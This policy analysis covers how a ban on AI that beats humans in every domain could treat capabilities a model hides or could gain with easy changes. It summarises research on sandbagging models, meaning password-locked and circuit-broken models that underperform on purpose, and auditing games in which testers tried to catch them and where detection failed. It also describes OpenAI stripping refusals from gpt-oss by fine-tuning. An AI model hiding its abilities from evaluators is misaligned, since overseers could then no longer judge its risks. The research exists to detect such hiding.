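*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden ability. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, failed. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

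Le and colleagues reached a different conclusion about steering. They compared a model's activations when it answered honestly with its activations when it underperformed, and found a direction that separated the two. They then set the activations to the honest value at a few layers, rather than nudging them along that direction. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this closed 94–101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on school science questions. Fine-tuning closed 90–103% of the gap, and adding random noise to the weights closed at most 3%.

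The method needs as few as two pairs of honest and dishonest examples, but the honest ones came from running the locked model with its password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Le and colleagues recovered about 90% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge when they used a few unlocked examples from the science questions, and about 28% when they didn't use the password at all. The headline figures therefore apply to an evaluator who has already seen the model behave honestly at least a few times.

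They also tested a harder kind of model, which had circuit-breaking on top of the password lock. The ability was still there, because with the password the model scored within four percentage points of the original's best. But nothing they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap, even though they had good tools and full access to the weights and knew the ability existed.

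The measured recovery also depends on how the model is scored. Le and colleagues tested the new method on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they checked only which answer letter the model favoured, but 35% when they let the model write freely, and much of that text was incoherent.

Niyigaba and colleagues report more problems with fine-tuning. They instructed four large models to answer questions badly, then tried to recover the models' real performance, measured by accuracy on a general-knowledge test. They compared their own method with fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their method finds the parts of the network whose connections change most when the model underperforms, then trains only those.

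| Model | Told to underperform | Five worked examples in the prompt | Random noise in the weights | Fine-tuning | Niyigaba and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have found nearly all of Qwen's hidden ability and almost none of Llama's. Fine-tuning was more dependable, but its results varied so much between runs that an evaluator who ran it only once could have wrongly concluded that the ability wasn't there. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights, its average accuracy was 64% on this test, give or take 19 points, and 77% on a science test, give or take 32.

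On two password-locked versions of Mistral, fine-tuning did worse than putting five worked examples in the prompt. Training all the weights brought average accuracy to 28% on one and 18% on the other, while the prompt brought it to 58% and 51%. Fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken versions, whereas Le and colleagues found the opposite.

Much of the disagreement between the two papers probably comes from their different locked models and training settings. In both papers, adding noise does poorly against a password lock. Regulators should therefore require several methods, with several runs of each, and count the best result that holds up when repeated.

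### Testers who did not know which models were hiding something

In those experiments the researchers knew that a model was hiding an ability, but an inspector wouldn't know this. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore set up a contest between two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and others at Anthropic or the nonprofit FAR.AI.

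One team prepared five models, and another team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed unless a trigger was present, and three were honest. To make the task harder, the first team also gave some of the models strange habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages halfway through an answer.

For the first 160 person-hours, the testers could prompt the models, read their answers and examine their internal activations, but not train them. They judged one of the five models correctly. They said they were confident that only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. Probes for signs of deception in a model's activations flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives in an honest model, and the testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

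One of the three honest models, Yew, was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was. The testers put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected a larger model to do better. Inspectors enforcing a ban could make the same mistake, since an expensive model with one weak domain would look suspicious.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They still judged only two of the five correctly, but training worked much better than anything else they had tried. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct solution raised its performance to at least its unlocked level, and the testers identified it as a sandbagger. They ran out of time to train the other sandbagger, Oak, on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration raised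 Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points.

The demonstrations had to come from the domain in which the model underperformed. Oak underperformed only at hacking, and training it on other tasks did not reveal this. Training the models not to refuse requests did not recover the hidden ability of either sandbagging model. An evaluator who suspects that a developer has kept a weakness in one domain should therefore collect good examples from that domain, which takes a lot of work if the list of domains is long.

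Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. One gained ten points on difficult science questions after a single demonstration, so the testers still believed it was sandbagging. This false alarm may not matter to someone enforcing a ban on reachable capability, because an ability that one example can bring out is within reach whether or not the model was hiding it.

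A higher score doesn't always mean greater ability, though. After one demonstration, most of the models played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, because their opponent always replied in the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Oak gained 35 points, but its trigger had unlocked only 13, so most of the gain was not hidden ability. It could have been real improvement or familiarity with the format of the test, and evaluators would have to try new tasks to find out.

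Taylor and colleagues don't estimate how often such testing would succeed in general, because they had only one team of testers and ten models, including those from an easier trial round. They recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations of the test tasks before relying on the scores. They also warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to unlock than one with a password.

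### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make the model. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Most drafters of bans have avoided setting such a specific limit on effort, although Wallace and colleagues did not limit the attacker's time.

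The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. One round of training removed the model's refusals while largely preserving its other abilities. They then trained it further to try to make it as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialised data, and at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model at that level would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes.

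In biology, the attack improved many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with a browser.

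Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general problems, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on promising approaches, which extra hacking practice didn't fix. None of the other methods they tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once.

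According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to High in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest. OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, and it chose the budget, the training data, the benchmarks and the threshold. The main comparison also relied on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below High. SecureBio's involvement helps, and METR was among the outsiders who gave feedback, but neither decided whether the model was safe to release.

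There are also reasons to take the result seriously. Few outsiders had training software as good as OpenAI's, so an independent laboratory might well have drawn less ability out of the model. The comparison with other open-weight models, if anything, overstated gpt-oss's relative ability, since Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. They acknowledge that better scaffolds, larger data sets or more pre-training on the biology that OpenAI had filtered out could have produced a stronger model.

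A ban would give developers a much stronger incentive to hold back when trying to raise a model's test scores. In 2025, OpenAI could still have released a model with somewhat higher scores by adding precautions, or offered it only through a paid service. If a high score in one last domain made a model illegal, a half-hearted attempt to raise that score would be worth billions of dollars to its developer, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that the engineers could have tried harder.

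### What codes and companies ask of testers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asks for more than a test of the finished product. The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks makers of the most powerful models to use state-of-the-art elicitation, reduce the risk of sandbagging, and match the skill of people who might realistically misuse the model. An evaluator working to that standard would consider only what a plausible criminal could do. Under a ban that covered everyone, evaluators would also have to consider what a well-funded company could do.

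Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning to bring out abilities in their evaluations. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss goes further, at least for open-weight models, saying that a rigorous assessment should cover a "reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. That is close to a definition of reachable capability, but "reasonable" and "feasibly" are as open to dispute as "easily" is in the American bills.

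The large companies also test some models without their safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology questions, and trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Testing without safeguards is the easiest requirement to write into law, because a developer knows which safeguards it has added.

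Training a model requires more access than most outsiders have. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that evaluators predict a model's worst behaviour better if they can alter its weights or activations as well as its prompts. Its fine-tuning experiments used at most 128 examples, so access matters more than computing power. In Taylor and colleagues' game, testers likewise misjudged Cedar until they could train it. An inspector who can only type questions into the public product is in a weaker position than those testers were at the start.

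Company frameworks also have a narrower purpose than an all-domains ban. Evaluators who want to know whether a model helps amateurs make a known pathogen can concentrate on biology. Under an all-domains ban, they would have to work on every domain in which the model fell short, then show that one system could have all the improvements at once, so they would be more likely to miss something. METR suggested that a small, experienced team could do its elicitation work within a month, but that was for a much smaller task.

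### What a failed attempt proves

Evaluators can try only some of the modifications that an effort limit allows, so:

*best score the evaluators found* ≤ *best score within the effort limit*

If evaluators get a model to outperform people at a task, and the result holds on fresh problems, the ability is reachable, and only the resources needed to reach it remain in dispute. After a failed attempt, the ability may still be reachable by another method or another run of the same one. Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model is the clearest case, since its remaining ability appeared only when the password was used.

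Test scores vary by chance, so evaluators who make fifty attempts and report the highest score will overstate what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned on one example for many rounds and selected the round with the largest gain on the test itself, which probably inflated some of their gains. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the best modification on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

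If evaluators look for a hidden ability and don't find one, that is stronger evidence that there is none when they are known to be good at finding such abilities. A regulator could test them by giving them a mix of locked and unlocked models without saying which are which, and counting how many locked ones they catch. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden ability. If the team finds such abilities nine times out of ten, a failure to find one lowers the chance to about 4%. If it finds them one time in five, a failure lowers the chance only to about 26%. Even 4% would be too low if abilities that researchers hide on purpose are easier to find than those that developers or models hide, as Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues suspect they may be.

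The size of the effort also matters. Wallace and colleagues put a large effort into gpt-oss and still got little improvement in hacking. That is fairly good evidence that the methods of 2025 offered no easy way to remove the weakness, and better evidence than a weekend of prompting would have given. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because anyone who downloaded the weights can apply every technique that researchers have published since.

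## How other laws treat products built to fall just outside a rule

Officials enforcing a ban on AI that surpasses humans in all domains would have to decide whether to judge a model with a weakness as it is or by what someone could soon turn it into. Other officials have faced that choice with computer chips, guns, vans and warships. In each case, a manufacturer or a navy built something that fell just outside a rule, but its owner could use it much like the thing the rule covered or later convert it into that thing.

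### Nvidia's slower chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, announced that companies would need a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds at once. One was a total performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

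Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. About a month after the announcement, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the faster H100. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so deliberately falling short of one was enough to avoid the requirement, just as weakness in one domain would be enough to escape a ban on AI that surpasses humans in all domains.

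The slower links did slow down training, because a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and they lose time waiting for one another's results. Buyers had no easy way to speed up the links, but they could write software that wasted less of that time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication.

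A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), said it had learned that some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. It dropped link speed from the test. That was the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The Bureau kept total performance and added a second measure:

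*performance density* = *total performance* / *chip area in square millimetres*

Density is there to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a large one. Three chips with a total performance of 1,600 each can match one chip at 4,800. If each has an area of 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.4, which is high enough to need a licence. The 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips were:

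| Total performance | Performance density | What a seller to China needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | To notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | To notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for an objection |

Officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. But the A800's total processing performance of 4,992 is above the 4,800 limit, so removing the link-speed test was enough to catch it.

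The table still did not cover a chip with a total just below 2,400 on a large piece of silicon. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of about 2.9, so none of the rows applied to it. It calculated much more slowly than the H800, but its links ran at full speed and its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025, 18 months after the Bureau had removed link speed from the rules, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speed.

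The government relented that summer and agreed to license the H20. In January 2026 the Bureau went further and replaced its presumption against licences for China with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second in memory speed. These include Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H800 that the Bureau had cut off in 2023.

The Bureau also had to decide whether to control products built around a chip. One company asked it to exempt computers containing a single controlled chip, as long as the manufacturer had not put the chip there to evade the rule. The Bureau refused because exporters could otherwise avoid the chip controls by selling the same chips inside something larger. The drafters of a ban on AI models would have to make a similar decision about whether to cover scaffolds built around a model.

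Regulators can measure a chip's performance and area, and a buyer can't easily raise either. Nobody has comparable numbers for a model's abilities. Astra's score on one set of games rose sharply when its harness changed, and anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them. The chip case is a better guide to rules based on computing power, such as the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, than to rules based on what a model can do.

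### How courts read "readily"

The closest equivalent to the phrase "easily be modified" in American AI bills is in gun law, where judges have been interpreting similar wording for more than fifty years. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as a weapon that fires, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. The definition specifically includes starter guns, which normally fire blanks. A separate statute on machine guns covers weapons that a person can "readily" restore to automatic fire.

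Several decisions depended on how long the work took. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that a batch of starter guns met the test because a person could convert one in no more than 12 minutes. In machine gun cases, courts have accepted 90 minutes, two hours, and four to six hours. The longest was an eight-hour working day in a properly equipped machine shop, in *United States v. Smith* (1973).

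The government lost *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980) because restoring the guns would have taken a master gunsmith and about $65,000 of equipment. The skill and tools required therefore matter as well as the time. A job that takes a day in an ordinary machine shop can legally count as easier than one that only a few specialists could do.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces both laws, set out eight factors for deciding what "readily" means. It put no number on any of them. All eight have a rough counterpart for AI models:

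| Factor | Question about a gun | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the work take? | Hours of training and testing |
| Ease | How difficult is it? | Whether a standard fine-tune is enough |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skill does it take? | Whether it takes a researcher or an ordinary programmer |
| Equipment | What tools does it take? | The number and type of chips |
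| Parts | Does it need extra parts, and are they easy to get? | Training data, or a ready-made component such as a vision network |
| Expense | How much does it cost? | Chip rental, data and wages |
| Scope | How much of the object has to change? | Whether to attach a notes file or retrain all the weights |
| Feasibility | Would the work damage or destroy the object? | Whether the model loses other abilities |

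Gun owners and manufacturers complained that "readily" was too vague. ATF (2022) replied that courts had applied the word for decades and repeatedly rejected that complaint. It cited a 2015 case in which the challengers argued that whether someone can readily convert an ammunition magazine depends on that person's skill and tools. The judges answered that the wording went back to at least 1994 and that nobody had shown it had caused confusion. Biden's executive order on AI left the same question open, since it did not specify who would be modifying the model. But the drafters of an AI statute could not cite decades of decisions, because "easily" has no such history in AI law.

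ATF also considers what a seller supplies with an object. A partly finished gun frame counts as a frame if the seller includes a jig (a guide that shows where to drill) and the buyer can then finish it quickly with hand tools and online instructions. A supplier who sells the same piece of metal to a manufacturer without the jig does not need a licence. Raw material, such as an unformed block of metal, never counts. An AI law could similarly consider whether the developer of a weakened model also published the missing training data or a script for repairing it. A manufacturer unsure about a product can ask ATF to classify it in advance, which makes the rule's vagueness less of a problem.

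ATF wrote the 2022 rule mainly because of gun kits. Companies had begun selling sets of parts that people could assemble at home, and some argued that they did not have to run background checks or stamp serial numbers on the parts because a kit was not a firearm. Police sent about 1,600 of these untraceable guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit used common tools and YouTube videos to make a working pistol from it in 21 minutes.

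The Supreme Court, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), upheld ATF's rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, needed only a comparison to decide that the kit was readily convertible:

1. Congress expressly counted starter guns as firearms.
2. A starter gun as sold doesn't fire bullets and isn't designed to, so Congress must have counted it because people can readily convert it.
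3. A person with no special knowledge can make the conversion in less than an hour with everyday tools.
4. Polymer80's kit takes no more time, effort, skill or equipment than that, so it is readily convertible too.

The Court therefore never had to say how many hours would be too many. Drafters of an AI ban could do the same by naming one repair that counts as easy, such as giving the forgetful model a notes file. Courts could then ask whether another repair is harder than that one.

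The Court rejected only the challengers' claim that no kit could ever be a firearm. Gorsuch compared the remaining difficulty to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and he left the harder kits for future cases. He thought the challengers' best argument was that Congress had explicitly covered combinations of parts when it defined silencers and bombs, but not when it defined firearms. He agreed that the firearm definition was narrower, but not that it excluded every kit. Drafters who want a ban to cover a model together with its tools could avoid that dispute by saying so in the definition.

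The kit also had to count as a "weapon" before its convertibility mattered. Gorsuch reasoned that people call an unfinished product by the finished product's name when its purpose is obvious, as with an unassembled IKEA table. That argument would be harder to make about a model with one weak domain. Polymer80's customers were plainly buying a pistol, whereas someone who buys a text-only assistant has bought a finished product that nobody would call an unfinished superintelligence.

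Gun law is least helpful as a guide to measurement. An ATF examiner can time how long it takes to turn a kit into a gun that fires. Anyone repeating the test will get a similar time, because the steps are known and a gun either fires or doesn't. Fine-tuning gives much less consistent results. Niyigaba and colleagues' scores varied widely between runs of the same repair. Two models can also score equally badly on a subject but need very different amounts of retraining, as Shilov and colleagues found with biology.

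Conversion can also become cheaper over time. When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, most people could not afford the equipment for making a gun at home. Tools and materials later became cheaper, so the word "readily" came to cover objects that it might not have covered before, although Congress had not amended it. AI techniques improve much faster than machine tools. A developer could release a legal model in March and learn in September that somebody had published an easy way to repair its weakness.

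### Ford's temporary seats

The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles, a difference of $4,500 on a van with a declared value of $20,000. In 2009, Ford began importing the Transit Connect, a small van, from its factory in Turkey. Customers ordered cargo vans, but Ford built them with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles, according to the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes.

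After Ford's vans cleared customs, but before they left the port, a contractor removed the seats. The contractor also took out the safety equipment, filled in the footwells to make a flat floor, and sometimes replaced the rear windows with metal panels, according to the blog post *Ford Analysis* (2017). The seats had no headrests, and Ford made later versions with fewer wires and cheaper fabric. In a court brief, *Government Response* (2019), U.S. government lawyers argued that Ford had designed the seat to "be scrapped", and they quoted Ford's own brief to show that the company had installed it to get a lower duty.

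Ford had a respectable legal argument. Customs officers traditionally classify goods in the condition in which they arrive, and since 1881 the Supreme Court has allowed importers to design goods for a lower duty as long as they deceive nobody. In 2017 the trade court ruled for Ford in a test case over a single shipment that had reached Baltimore in December 2011. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in June 2019 (*Ford Motor Co. v. U.S.*). Justia's summary, *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2019), explains that the trade court was wrong to ignore how Ford intended people to use the van, because intended use helps show whether a vehicle is "principally designed" to carry passengers.

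Business groups objected that the ruling departed from settled principles. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that the ruling would leave importers uncertain about what they owed, but the appeals court declined to rehear the case in October 2019, and the Supreme Court refused to hear it in June 2020. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims that it had misclassified and undervalued the vans. The settlement included no finding that Ford had broken the law.

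If a similar rule applied to AI, a court could consider how a developer expected customers to use its model, even if the developer claimed the model was weak in one domain. Evidence would be easy to find if the developer, like Ford, altered its own product. A company that sold a model without memory and then installed a memory module for every customer would have little defence.

A careful developer would leave it to other people to remove the weakness. Ford controlled every step, from the customer's order to the contractor at the port, so officials could compare what it declared with what it delivered. A developer that publishes a model's weights may have thousands of customers with different purposes, and can truthfully say that it doesn't know them all. It might also publicly discourage people from removing the weakness while expecting them to do it.

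A remedy that depends on use can also come too late. More than twelve years passed between the Baltimore shipment and the settlement, but the only loss was unpaid duty, which Ford could pay later. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it once people have downloaded it.

### Cruisers with room for bigger guns

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into heavy cruisers, with guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, with guns of 6.1 inches or less, and limited each navy's total tonnage of each type. Japan's allowance for heavy cruisers was 108,400 tons, and twelve ships had already used it up.

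Japan therefore built the four ships of the Mogami class as light cruisers. Each carried fifteen guns of 6.1 inches, exactly the limit, in five triple turrets. But the designers made the mountings large enough for a dockyard to replace the triple turrets with twin turrets of 8-inch guns. The first ship entered service in 1935, after Japan had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1939 and 1940 dockyards fitted all four ships with ten 8-inch guns each.

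Rival navies had no good remedy while the treaties were in force. Governments had to tell one another the displacement, dimensions and largest gun of each new ship, but they had no right to inspect the ships. Japan declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons, but the ships were much heavier. The United States responded by building large light cruisers, the Brooklyn class, with fifteen 6-inch guns. A second London treaty, in 1936, capped new light cruisers at 8,000 tons, but Japan had already walked out of the negotiations.

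Inspectors could have caught the false displacement, but the guns complied with the treaty when the ships entered service. Inspectors could have acted on the guns only if the treaty had also covered those that a ship could easily receive later. Article XIV of the Washington treaty had a similar rule for merchant ships. It prohibited preparing them in peacetime for conversion into warships, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The treaty had no matching rule for cruiser turrets.

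A government that signed an AI treaty could follow Japan's example by keeping a model with one weak domain and a repair ready to apply on the day it left the treaty. Other governments would get much less warning than Japan's rivals did. Replacing a cruiser's turrets takes months in a dockyard, and the ship is hard to hide. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempt to restore missing knowledge to a model took less than a day. It largely failed, but a better method might take no longer.

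Later rules on missile exports took possible conversion into account. Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit these exports. Its strictest controls apply to rockets that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A manufacturer might offer a missile that carries 400 kilograms for 400 kilometres and claim that these controls don't apply because its payload is too small. But a rocket with a heavier warhead and the same fuel flies less far, so members have agreed to consider how payload can be traded for range. If the same missile could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, it falls under the strictest controls, even if the manufacturer never sells it with that warhead. Engineers can work this out from the rocket's mass, fuel and thrust without launching it. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how much ability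 in one domain a developer could gain by giving up ability in another.

### Comparing the remedies

| Product | How it stayed outside the rule | What it took to get the restricted result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Slower links between chips | Software that used the links better | A new measure |
| Polymer80's kit | Sold in parts, with an unfinished frame | 21 minutes with common tools | A test of how easy conversion is |
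| Ford's Transit Connect | Temporary rear seats | Unbolting the seats and levelling the floor | A look at intended use |
| Mogami-class cruisers | Guns at the 6.1-inch limit | New turrets and months in a dockyard | None that worked; inspection might have caught the false tonnage |
| Missiles with a light payload | Payload below 500 kilograms | A heavier warhead and a shorter flight | A calculation of the payload–range trade |

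A new measure gives manufacturers the most certainty, since they can check a chip against the threshold before selling it, but knowing the threshold also helps them design the next exempt product. Nvidia took about a month to offer a chip that avoided the 2022 rule, and the Bureau took a year to respond, even without publishing a proposal first. It argued that a six-month delay before the 2022 rule took effect would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Each revision also makes the rules longer. The Bureau received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, including a complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation.

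A legislature updating the measure in an all-domains ban would probably add domains, raise the scores that count as weak, or replace the requirement for every domain with a total score. Developers would know about each change in advance and could choose a different weakness. If they could do this as quickly as Nvidia changed its chips, the law would always lag behind them.

A test based on actual use is harder to defeat by redesigning the product, because Ford could have fitted better seats and still lost if it went on removing them at the port. Such a test is useful against a developer that sells a weakened system together with the repair, but it does little against one that has no part in the repair. It is therefore better as a supplement to a ban than as the foundation for one.

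Inspection differs from the other remedies because it can only show whether a product breaks an existing rule. An inspector with full access to the forgetful model would confirm that it has no long-term memory, so the model would be legal under an all-domains ban. Access to the weights becomes much more valuable if the rule covers repairs, since inspectors can then try to make them.

A conversion test is the only one of the four that applies directly to a weakness someone could remove, and it doesn't need rewriting for every new product. But settling how it applies takes time. ATF adopted its rule in 2022, the Supreme Court didn't uphold it until 2025, and the ruling left the status of less complete kits undecided. Advance classification shortens that wait for manufacturers willing to submit their products, and an AI regulator could offer the same service. Its answers would need an expiry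 date, because a newly published technique might make a hard-to-remove weakness easy to remove.

The answers would also be less reliable than ATF's. ATF's tester built the pistol in 21 minutes, which showed that a novice needed no more time than that. The true minimum is probably not much lower, because everyone knows which parts go where. If a regulator's engineers took three months to repair a model, they would have shown only that the job takes no more than three months, and somebody else might do it in an afternoon.

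## Arguments for and against counting reachable capability

A conversion test for AI needs more exact wording than "easily modified" before anyone can judge whether it is a good idea. Sanders and Casar gave no reason for the phrase in their one-page summary, and few people have debated it in print. Most of the arguments for and against such a test are therefore inferences from how models and laws work, and only some have a known advocate.

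### The two rules

Suppose a ban lists *n* domains and sets a threshold *t*ᵢ for each. Write *s*ᵢ(*M*) for the score of model *M* in domain *i*. Under the demonstrated rule, *M* is illegal if:

*s*ᵢ(*M*) ≥ *t*ᵢ for every domain *i*

For the reachable rule, let *S* be a set of modifications, such as a fine-tune and a notes file. Write *M* + *S* for the model after all of them, *c*(*S*) for what they cost together, and *B* for the effort limit in dollars. *M* is illegal if there is some set *S* for which:

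*c*(*S*) ≤ *B*, and *s*ᵢ(*M* + *S*) ≥ *t*ᵢ for every domain *i*

The reachable rule covers every model that the demonstrated rule covers, because the set *S* can be empty. Raising *B* can only add models. The same set has to work for all the domains at once, so a repair that restores memory but ruins arithmetic doesn't count. The cost is also counted for the whole set. It may be less than the sum of the costs of the separate repairs if one of them helps in several domains, or more if they interfere with one another.

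An invented example shows how the rules differ. A ban lists ten domains. A developer spends $1 billion training a model, and the law sets *B* at 1% of that, which is $10 million. The model could turn out in three ways:

- **The cheap-fix version** fails one domain, and a $5 million repair would bring it up to the threshold. It is legal under the demonstrated rule and illegal under the reachable rule.
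- **The costly-fix version** also fails one domain, but the cheapest repair costs $200 million. It is legal under both rules.
- **The three-gap version** fails three domains, and each repair costs $4 million. The total is $12 million, so it is legal under both rules.

The three-gap result looks perverse, because the model is legal even though each of its weaknesses is easier to remove than the one that makes the cheap-fix version illegal. A developer could therefore escape the reachable rule by adding two more cheap weaknesses. The legislature could prevent this by applying the limit to each domain separately, which is the looser of the two possible readings of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. But then a model that failed all ten domains would be illegal if each repair cost $10 million, although the total of $100 million is not a modest effort.

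A limit on the total cost of repairs works better if the ban also applies to anyone who modifies a model. A customer who pays $4 million to repair one domain of the three-gap version has a model that is $8 million short of the threshold. That is close enough for the ban to cover it, so the customer has already made an illegal model and can't lawfully go on to repair the other two domains. Someone willing to break the law would still need only $12 million to repair all three.

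### Choosing the effort limit

The example sets *B* as a share of the training cost. A legislature could instead choose a fixed sum, or the amount an outsider could spend on a model whose weights are public. The table compares a fixed sum of $10 million, a 1% share, and an outsider's budget of $1 million. All figures are invented.

| Model | Fixed sum of $10 million | 1% of training cost | Outsider with $1 million |
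|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $1 billion, one $500,000 gap | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal if the weights are public |
| Cost $1 billion, one $5 million gap | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Cost $1 billion, three $4 million gaps | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Cost $100 million, one $5 million gap | Illegal | Legal (the limit is $1 million) | Legal |
| Cost $30 billion, one $200 million gap | Legal | Illegal (the limit is $300 million) | Legal |

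A fixed sum applies the same standard to equally dangerous models, since someone with $10 million can buy the same repair whatever the original model cost. AI bills have included dollar figures before. The Illinois bill SB 3444 counts a model as "frontier" if its computing cost exceeds $100 million, even if it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But that figure covers the original training, not later changes to the model.

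A fixed sum buys more every year. If the price of a given repair halved annually, a $200 million repair would cost less than $10 million after a little over four years. Eventually, training a new model that passed every domain might cost only $10 million. Every model would then be illegal, however weak, because replacing all of its weights would be a modification within the limit. To prevent this, the legislature would have to keep *B* well below the cost of training such a model from scratch. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill has a suitable mechanism. According to The Standard, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and has the head of the new department adjust that figure every year.

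A limit set as a share of the training cost has a different justification. If a repair costs 1% of what the developer has already spent, the developer has done nearly all the work of building the prohibited model. A 1% limit would also cover many of the additions that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, whose one-time costs were often below 0.1% of pre-training. But it favours efficient developers for no good reason. A company that trains an equally able model for $100 million gets a limit of $1 million, so a weakness that costs $5 million to repair would be legal. Distillation makes the problem worse. If a developer spent $20 million distilling a $1 billion model, the copy's limit would be $200,000, unless the law used the source model's cost.

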